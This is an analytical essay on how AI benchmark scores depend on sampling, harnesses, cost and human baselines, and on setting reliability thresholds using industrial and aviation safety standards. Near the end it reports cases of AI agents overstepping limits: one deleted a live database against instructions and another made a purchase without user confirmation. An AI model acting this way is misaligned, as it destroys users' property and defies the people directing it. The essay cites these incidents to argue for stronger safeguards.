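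A year later, the question was how much computing power a system could use to reach a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported two scores for a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few grids of coloured squares. The system scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, did not explain how the system turned its samples into an answer.

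ARC Prize had set 85% as the target for its grand prize, and only the larger run, at 87.5%, reached it. But ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a limit of $10,000, and at the prices ARC Prize now uses, the smaller run cost $2,680 and the larger one $456,000. The extra spending comes to roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved, compared with about $5 for a person to solve one. ARC Prize put the smaller run's 75.7% on the leaderboard and published the 87.5% with its cost. It had already argued, when OpenAI released o1-preview, that scores alone were no longer enough to compare models.

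ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released to customers did much worse, scoring 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model with less computing power available to it. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but would have scored about 30% if missing answers had counted as failures. ARC Prize kept that result off the leaderboard, partly because the answers that came back first were more often correct.

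### Grok 3's majority votes

In February 2025 xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. The announcement labelled the score "cons@64", so xAI did disclose the method. An OpenAI employee objected to the comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, whose score came from single attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

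| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | none given |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With one answer per question, OpenAI's model ranks first and Grok 3 last. The order reverses if the two xAI models are scored by a vote over 64 answers while OpenAI's model still gets one. The vote puts Grok 3 ahead of the other xAI model, presumably because Grok 3's correct answers were spread over more of the questions. Grok 3 would miss an 85% threshold with a single answer but reach it with the vote.

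Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix points out that xAI's comparison favoured its new model, whereas OpenAI had given the 64 answers to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini-high could beat it with only one. Others in the discussion said that even an equal number of answers wouldn't make the comparison fair unless the models also had similar computing budgets.

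### Anthropic's "high compute" scores

Anthropic also used multiple samples, but its figures were easier to compare because it reported scores both with and without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, launched the same month as Grok 3, scored 61.3% on the previous year's AIME, or 80.0% with parallel attempts. R&D World listed these beside Grok 3's 83.9% and 93.3%, so readers could compare the two lower scores separately from the two higher ones.

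When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it published two SWE-bench Verified scores for each model, one from a simpler set-up and one with what it called "high compute". Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% in the simpler set-up and 79.4% with high compute, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%. Sonnet 4 would therefore meet an 80% threshold only with high compute.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes the method in an appendix. The system made several attempts at each repair, discarded any that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. It used no information from the hidden tests, so this was a true best-of-n score. But the appendix doesn't give the number of attempts or their cost, and outsiders had no access to the scoring model.

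According to the same appendix, OpenAI's scores covered 477 of the 500 problems, while Claude's covered all of them. If a model solved 75% of the 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 71.6% to 76.2%. In practice the difference is probably much smaller. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that developers have often left out problems that wouldn't run properly on their equipment. When Epoch AI checked the effect of leaving out 16 such problems, GPT-5 Mini's score changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

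Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, averaged over ten trials without parallel attempts. R&D World gives a score of 82% with parallel attempts. The lower score also depended on the set-up, because the prompt told the model to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times".

Some developers doubted that customers would pay for this kind of sampling. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* says the company tried simple ways of combining attempts, including majority voting, but did not pursue them because the extra cost was "not realistic for real-world usage". Augment Code sells a coding agent, so it had commercial reasons to care about cost.

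### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest gap so far came from a change of harness. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so neither figure is a success rate.

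ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by summarising them, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six effort settings:

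| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's results far more than the effort setting did. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less.

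In its launch post, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test could no longer measure improvement. The post's table listed Astra's 99.9% alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The other two scores came from the Standard harness.

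The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the comparison with Sol and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat. It gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize says it is keeping the Standard harness because a shared interface allows a consistent comparison between providers, and because a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize measured the higher score itself and will publish both kinds of result from now on. But it says it is "not claiming" Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

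Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued against the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

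This is a good reason to test Astra with those features, but it applies to Sol too. If Sol scored near 38% on the games used to test Astra, the fair comparison would be with Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and the gap would be about 62 points instead of 92. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of games differ.

Rival models can also score far higher with other software. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. These results suggest that much of the gap in OpenAI's table came from the choice of software. They don't establish that Opus 5 is as good as Astra, because a harness can do part of the task itself.

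### Whether users are buying the whole system

The main defence of these scores is that customers use whole systems, which may include sampling, memory and a selector. If a company sells the whole system, the score describes a product that customers can use. xAI sells Grok 4 Heavy, for example, in which several agents work on the same question. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives scores on that exam of 44.4% for Heavy, 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools and 25.4% for Grok 4 alone.

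Astra's 99.9% is easy to defend because developers can turn on the same features themselves, and the run cost less than any in the Standard harness. Claude 4's high-compute scores are harder to defend because they relied on a private scoring model. When xAI announced Grok 3, it told users to press a "Think" button but didn't say that pressing it would produce 64 answers and a vote. Customers could not buy the o3 preview that scored 87.5%.

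A good defence of a score doesn't justify an unequal comparison. Someone choosing between two products needs to know what each can do at a price she would pay, so each should be tested with its best available set-up. Someone comparing the models themselves needs both tested with the same set-up. OpenAI's row for ARC-AGI-3 met neither need, because OpenAI used the new model's own harness for that model and the generic one for the others.

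The rival model has to be retested to make such a comparison fair, because voting doesn't add the same number of points to every model's score. It added 16 points to Grok 3's result on the AIME and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) likewise found that the benefits of extra reasoning vary between kinds of task and shrink as problems get harder.

These disputes don't mean that launch scores are generally inflated. Epoch AI compared companies' own scores on the GPQA science questions with its own results and found no significant difference for any of the top models it checked. It noted that companies could in principle inflate their scores by voting. The check covered only selected models and could have missed a small boost.

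### Checks on a launch table

Most of the information needed to judge a launch score is in the footnotes or the appendix, if the company has published it at all. A reader should look for five things:

- Samples: how many answers or attempts the system made for each task. "Parallel compute" with no number is not enough. An average over ten separate trials is still a single-attempt score, whereas the best of ten is not.
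- Selection method: whether the system voted, used a scoring model or ran tests, and whether customers can use the same method.
- Harness: which software ran the model, what the model could remember and which tools it had. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code, and warned that the human testers had no such tools.
- Cost: dollars per task, the date of the prices and the number of tokens. ARC Prize has repriced its o3 tests since 2024, and one run that Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded at $6,677 now appears at $66,772. That figure works out at about $600 per million tokens, while the other runs in the table use $80.
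- The same settings for every row: whether each model had the same tasks, limits, effort and number of samples. OpenAI gave Sol 5.5% on a set of recent software vulnerabilities but explained in a footnote that a limit of 300 turns had held it back, and that it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the first figure and a little over three times the second.

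## Using human success rates as the standard

Skilled people also fail at tasks, so a 100% success rate is often the wrong standard for an AI system. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, people succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. An 80% threshold on that benchmark is above the human success rate, so a system that scored 75% would fall short of the threshold despite outperforming those people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2% on a single attempt, about two percentage points below the human rate.

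A threshold near 100% is reasonable for tasks where people rarely fail, such as copying a number from an invoice. But human success rates can vary widely even within one test. To estimate time horizons on the AIME, a math competition, a METR researcher imagined a student who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, which he thought would rank roughly in the top 250 in the United States. He estimated that this student would have a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last, so even a student this strong would not meet a 90% threshold on every question.

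### Which humans

The human reference could be the average person tested, the median professional, the best individual, or a panel that gets credit for a task if any one member solves it. These can have very different success rates on the same test.

ARC-AGI-1, the set of grid puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 did well, has several human baselines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the original private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. *H-ARC* (2024) describes a larger test in which about ten people recruited online tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. But ARC Prize (2025) lists an average human score of only 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1.

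The gap is even wider on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's launch table from March 2025 lists an average human score of 60% and a score of 100% for a "human panel (at least 2 humans)". A system that scored 70% would be 10 points above human level by the first standard and 30 points below it by the second.

The 100% was guaranteed in advance, because ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each one. If each of n people independently has a probability p of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is

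1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With nine people, a task that only one person in five can solve has a 56% chance of passing the screening. The panel's score therefore shows that the tasks are solvable, but not that any one person could solve them all. It resembles pass@k, with different people in place of repeated attempts. ARC Prize gives AI systems two attempts per task, the same as each person had, so their scores are more comparable to the average tester's score than to the panel's.

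Even the average human success rate depends on how it is calculated. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that 407 people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids that didn't make it into the final benchmark. They also give success rates of 66% and, with results grouped by task, 75%. They counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so people who glanced at a puzzle and moved on lowered the average. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones.

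ARC Prize changed its human reference for ARC-AGI-3 after the test's release. For each level of a game, the score compares the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human figure, h:

level score = (h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15

On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize changed h, the human action count used in scoring, from the second-lowest count to the median, because a lucky early choice could have too much effect on the old figure (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 90 actions, and an AI system takes 50. The system scores 25% against the second-best person and 64% against the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this and a smaller change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the best AI systems were scoring below 1% at the time.

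That median covers only people who finished the level. On the 25 public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten testers of one game beat it, but only two of 14 beat another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the private games, which determine the official scores, as significantly harder. A typical tester would therefore score well below 100%, even though 100% is supposed to represent the median human.

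| Test | Human reference | Tasks solved | Year reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average tester | 64.2% | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Better of two individuals | 98% | 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | At least one of about ten people | 98.8% | 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester | 60% | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two of about ten people | 100% | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | All plays | 42% | 2026 |
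| ARC-AGI-3, public games | At least two people | 100% | 2026 |

The figures for ARC-AGI-1 cover different sets of puzzles, so the choice of reference explains only part of the spread.

A panel is good for finding out whether a task is possible, but it is a poor measure of what a person can do. The average of a broad sample is better suited to claims about ordinary human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Most of those adults couldn't repair a compiler, so claims about professional work need professionals as the reference, as in the percentile definitions of AGI. The best individual's performance matters mainly for claims that a system is superhuman.

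Whichever reference a tester chooses, readers need to know how the tester measured it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for testers to report how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they were given. It also calls for a description of any important differences between the human test and the AI one.

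### METR's human baselines

METR bases its time horizons on how long skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe them as specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

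According to Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR paid its human baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest also received the full rate times that average. At $80 an hour, on a task that took three hours on average, a baseliner earned an extra $120 for completing it and another $240 for being the fastest.

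Witkin objects that hourly pay rewarded slow work, which would make tasks look longer and AI systems look more capable. The bonuses at least partly offset this, since working an extra hour in the example would earn $80 but could cost $240. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that the scheme encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

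Kwa and colleagues report that people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks, or 51%. An appendix gives a total of about 460 attempts after some screening, which would make the success rate 62%. They left failed attempts out of the task times because estimating how the chance of success grows with time would have required many more attempts per task, and because many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of the right expertise.

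Leaving out failures probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes AI models look worse. If only the quickest two of five people finish a task, we learn little about how long the other three would have needed. The effect is largest for long tasks, which baseliners often failed more than half the time. METR did correct for human failure when it estimated a time horizon for OSWorld, dividing each task's time by 0.7236, which made every task 38% longer. The same correction would double the length of a task that half of baseliners fail.

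Witkin's strongest criticism is that METR's sample of baseliners is too small to represent all software engineers. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. This seriously weakens any claim that a model can do a typical engineer's five-hour task. The direction of the bias is less clear, since engineers with these backgrounds may well be faster than average, and shorter human times would lower the models' time horizons.

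A human standard depends heavily on which people are measured. On a handful of real problems in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

The growth trend is more robust than the time horizon of any one model. METR found that adding random errors to the human times had little effect on the trend, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. If METR's estimates of how long those tasks take humans are consistently too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

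### Where the human and AI curves cross

METR could also compare AI models with its baseliners' success rates, which fall on longer tasks as the models' do. Fitting the same logistic curve to the baseliners gives them a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

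A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, proposes using the baseliners' curve anyway. Its author measures the task length at which the human and AI curves cross. Below that length the model is more reliable than the baseliners, and above it they are more reliable than the model. Let a be the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and b the slope, as in METR's formula. The crossing point t, in minutes, is then

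log₂ t = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

For GPT-5, the crossing point was 269 minutes, almost twice its 50% time horizon of 137 minutes. Across successive models, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% time horizon over the same period.

The author argues against a fixed threshold because people don't meet it either. Extending the baseliners' curve gives them about a 3% chance of success on a month-long task, so it is odd to require 50% or 80% of a "human-level" AI system. This is a good objection to using METR's time horizons to measure how close AI is to human performance. But it assumes that difficulty keeps rising with task length, up to a month, as it does in METR's tasks. Some month-long jobs consist of many easy steps, and people may be much more reliable at those.

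The crossing point is also extremely sensitive to errors in the human curve. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was nearly parallel to the baseliners', with a slope of 0.40 compared with their 0.38 or 0.39. As a result, the formula put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, a figure the author warns against taking literally. He then supposes that better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that the baseliners' curve gives. Under that assumption, Opus 4.5's crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes. The crossing point of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fall from 440 minutes to 39.4, putting it ahead of Opus 4.5.

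Comparing success rates at particular task lengths avoids this instability. The table makes this comparison for Opus 4.5, using the post's slopes and METR's 50% time horizons.

| Task length | Opus 4.5 | METR's baseliners | Stronger baseliners (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 38% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

In every row, Opus 4.5 does better than METR's baseliners but worse than the assumed stronger ones. The assumed improvement raises the human success rate by 17 to 28 percentage points but divides the crossing point by about 12 billion. We therefore can't tell from METR's data whether Opus 4.5 had reached the level of a well-motivated professional. Better human baselines would help settle that, as the author says.

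His forecasts of when AI models would overtake people at every task length depend less on the human baseline. The date is September 2026 if people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks, December 2026 if they succeed on 50%, and April 2027 if they succeed on 80%. But for all three dates, he assumes that growth keeps accelerating along a particular curve. Extending the trend in the models' slopes instead gives a date around 2029.

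### When matching people isn't enough

Even with a good human baseline, an AI system that fails as often as people do may cause more trouble, because it can fail everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 offices each process the same unusual form, and a clerk has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If the clerks make mistakes independently, about 50 offices will get it wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 80. Now suppose every office uses the same AI model, which also has a 5% chance of error and gives the same answer everywhere. The average number of errors is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 offices get the form wrong.

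Using several models may not solve this. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, partly because long tasks are hard for all of them. People also find the same things difficult, as the ARC-AGI-3 testers did, and clerks who learned from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake.

AI errors may also be harder to spot or fix. A METR researcher thinks a system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

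One reply is that organisations don't rely on people to be right every time either. They review work, audit samples and ask for second opinions, and they can do the same with an AI system's work. This is a good answer if the checks catch AI errors as often as human ones. Let e be the share of results that are wrong and c the share of those errors that a check catches. The share of results that are wrong and get past the check is

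e × (1 − c)

If people make errors in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, 2% of results contain unnoticed errors. If an AI system has the same error rate but its mistakes look more plausible, so reviewers catch only half, that share rises to 5%. The system would need a 96% success rate to bring it down to 2%, compared with 90% for people. An organisation can measure both catch rates by planting known human and AI errors in the work it sends to reviewers.

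The check also has to be independent of the system that did the work, because AI judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, as Iyengar found.

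## Setting the threshold by the cost of failure

A tester can also set the threshold according to the consequences of failure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful for writing photo captions but cause serious financial losses when paying suppliers, regardless of how well people do either job.

Suppose a success is worth B, a failure costs L, and leaving the task undone is worth nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p, letting it act gains pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

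p > L / (L + B)

If a success is worth $10, the threshold is 50% when a failure costs $10, 80% when it costs $40 and 99% when it costs $990. Someone who picks an 80% threshold out of habit in effect assumes that a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good. The same arithmetic applies to exams that deduct points for wrong answers.

The formula compares the agent with doing nothing, but usually somebody else would do the job. Suppose a person succeeds with probability h and costs s more per task than the agent. The agent is then the better choice when

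p > h − s / (L + B)

If a person succeeds 99.5% of the time and costs $5 more than the AI system, the system's threshold is 89.5% when a failure costs $40 and 99% when it costs $990.

Another option is to have a person review the agent's work. If a review costs r and catches every error, it saves (1 − p)L on average, so skipping it pays only when

p > 1 − r / L

If an uncaught error costs $40, a $2 review is worth dropping once the agent's success rate exceeds 95%. If the error costs $990, the rate must exceed 99.8%, so an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time is good enough to use only with review. If reviewers catch only a share c of the errors, cL replaces L, the cost of an uncaught error, in the calculation. At c = 50%, the threshold for the $40 task falls from 95% to 90% because the review prevents fewer errors, even though each uncaught error still costs $40.

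All three formulas treat L as an average, which can hide rare disasters. If 99 failures out of 100 cost $1 each and the other costs $99,000, the average is about $990. A small firm could probably absorb regular losses of $990, but a single loss of $99,000 might close it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Safety engineers set a separate limit for each kind of dangerous failure.

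### Safety integrity levels

The most widely used limits for industrial equipment come from IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety systems that contain electronics or software, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. A safety function is one protective action by such a system, for example opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022). Each function, rather than the whole machine, gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

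The standard measures failure in two ways, depending on how often a function has to act. An emergency valve may go unused for years, so the standard measures the chance that it fails when needed. It calls this low-demand mode and applies it to functions that have to act less than about once a year. For functions that have to act more often or run continuously, it measures dangerous failures per hour. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* lists furnace burner control and fly-by-wire flight controls as continuous functions. When one of these fails, the hazard follows directly unless something else intervenes.

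Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the bands for both modes (10⁻⁵ means one in 100,000):

| Level | Chance of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

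The figures in the second column are 10,000 times lower than those in the first, mostly because they are per hour rather than per demand. A year has 8,760 hours, so one failure in 10⁸ hours is roughly one in 10,000 years. A valve that fails once in 10,000 demands and faces one demand a year has about the same accident rate. The accident rate is the number of demands per year multiplied by the chance of failure on each demand. In Lundteigen's example, a function fails once in 200 demands, so an emergency that happens every year leads to an accident once every 200 years.

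Summaries of the standard often get these numbers wrong by a factor of ten. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest failure figures anyone may claim for a single system. A guidance page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the on-demand limit as 10⁻⁶. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the requirement for SIL 4 as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but that is the strict end of the band, and any function below 10⁻⁴ qualifies.

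A function that works on 95% of demands falls within the numerical range for SIL 1, but its designer would need much more than a test result to claim that level. The figures work best for random hardware failures, such as worn-out parts. Errors in software or in the specification are systematic, meaning that they recur whenever the same conditions do, and IEC accepts that it is generally impossible to put a probability on them. The standard therefore adds requirements for design, software methods, staff competence and documentation, which get stricter as the level rises. Systematic errors are common, and IEC cites a British study that traced 44% of 34 control-system incidents mainly to the specification.

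### Aviation's failure classes

Aircraft regulators grade failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people on board. In the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers of large aircraft a target for each class of "failure condition", meaning the effect of one or more failures, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. Each target is an average probability per flight hour.

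| Class | Typical effect | Target for each failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

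The FAA sets no target for failures that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen. For minor failures, it gives a figure only for reference and doesn't ask manufacturers to calculate anything.

The best-known of these numbers, one in a billion, applies only to failures that would cause a catastrophe. It is a rate per flight hour, so it can't be compared directly with a success rate per task. It also applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a goal of no more than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions. The FAA's targets don't require everything on an aircraft to work 99.9999999% of the time, so they give no basis for requiring AI agents to do so on every task. IEC 61508 also limits only dangerous failures. If an emergency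 valve shuts down a plant for no reason, the owner loses money, but the valve has usually failed safely.

The FAA lets manufacturers of aviation software rely on "development assurance" instead of demonstrating a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which would take an impractical amount of testing. It notes that exhaustive tests of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can list all the states a system might get into. Under development assurance, manufacturers must show that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them and that a fault in one part can't spread. The more serious the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. For software, the FAA refers manufacturers to the industry standard DO-178, currently DO-178C.

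With narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't allow aircraft designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability of that failure is very low. Designers must assume that each part will fail at some point.

### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents' failures also differ enormously in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites one case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and another in which OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. A benchmark might count either as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted spreadsheet. The paper's harm score distinguishes failures by severity, but it gives the worst violations only four times the weight of the mildest, whereas the FAA's targets become 100 times stricter with each severity class.

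The FAA expects designers to begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each function stopped working or worked incorrectly. Developers could do the same with an agent's tools. For an agent that handles refunds, turning down a valid claim might be a minor failure, paying the wrong customer a major one, and erasing the customer records a catastrophic one. Each kind of failure would have its own target, and the company couldn't tell from a 95% success rate whether the agent met any of them.

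The assessment should include failures that nobody notices at the time. Suppose a company relies on backups in case its agent deletes something, and the backup system has a one in 10,000 chance of silently breaking each hour. One way to satisfy the FAA on hidden faults like this is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below one in 1,000. By that standard, the company would have to test its backups at least every ten hours, and testing them weekly would exceed the limit by a factor of about 17.

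Whoever sets a target should also state the conditions in which it applies. Aircraft equipment has to work throughout the operating limits in the flight manual, and in any turbulence, lightning or rain that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet. For an AI agent, the conditions might cover languages, websites, tools and a spending limit, with a requirement to hand over to a person outside them. The FAA also doesn't let designers take a risk that arises in only one phase of flight and average it over the whole flight. Similarly, thousands of harmless file searches shouldn't count towards an agent's failure rate on bank transfers.

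Deliberate attacks make these limits harder to set. The FAA's list of outside events leaves out sabotage, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* doesn't test attacks. But an agent that reads email from strangers will eventually receive a message designed to mislead it, so for that agent an attack is an expected operating condition, like bad weather. IEC 61508 is the better model here because it requires designers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards.

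Development assurance is the hardest part to transfer. Programmers can check conventional flight software against written requirements, whereas a language model learns most of its behaviour from data. Engineers once had similar doubts about industrial software. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers didn't trust them with safety because software faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them. IEC 61508, published in 1998, made software acceptable by controlling how people develop it, but language models don't yet have equally mature methods.

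### Why two copies are not two safeguards

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by adding a second safeguard. If two independent checks each miss 5% of errors, only 0.25% get past both. Using the same model for both checks may achieve much less, because both runs may miss the same errors. The earlier formula for pass^2 gives the size of the effect when we apply it to misses:

chance that both runs miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

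The result can be anywhere from 0.25%, if the model is equally likely to miss every error, to 5%, if it always misses the same ones.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless designers can show that they are independent. By that rule, two copies of one model count as one safeguard until someone shows that they fail independently, because they share the same training and probably miss many of the same errors. They may also receive the same information, so a forged invoice can cause both copies to fail, just as a broken sensor can cause errors in every system that relies on it.

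HSE recommends using different technology, manufacturers or software for safeguards meant to be independent. A model from another company may help, but the benefit will probably be limited because METR found that different models tend to succeed at the same tasks. A simple program that compares the account number on an invoice with a verified list is probably more independent, since it fails for different reasons. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common-cause failures in the standard's third edition, on which voting was due to close on 13 November 2026.

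### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose an agent pays 95% of a company's invoices correctly and sends the other 5% to the wrong account. A correct payment saves $10 of staff time and a wrong one costs $990, so the threshold for letting the agent act alone is 99%. At 95%, the company loses an average of $40 per invoice (0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $990).

The company could add a check before each payment goes out. HSE says that designers typically assume a plant operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best. The table applies those rates to a reviewer who costs $2 per invoice. It also includes a second copy of the agent's model, which costs nothing and is assumed to catch half the errors. In this example, every check approves all the correct payments, and stopping a wrong one adds no further cost.

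| Check | Wrong payments per 1,000 invoices | Average gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −$40.00 |
| Second copy of the model | 25 | −$15.25 |
| Typical reviewer | 5 | $2.55 |
| Best reviewer | 0.5 | $7.01 |

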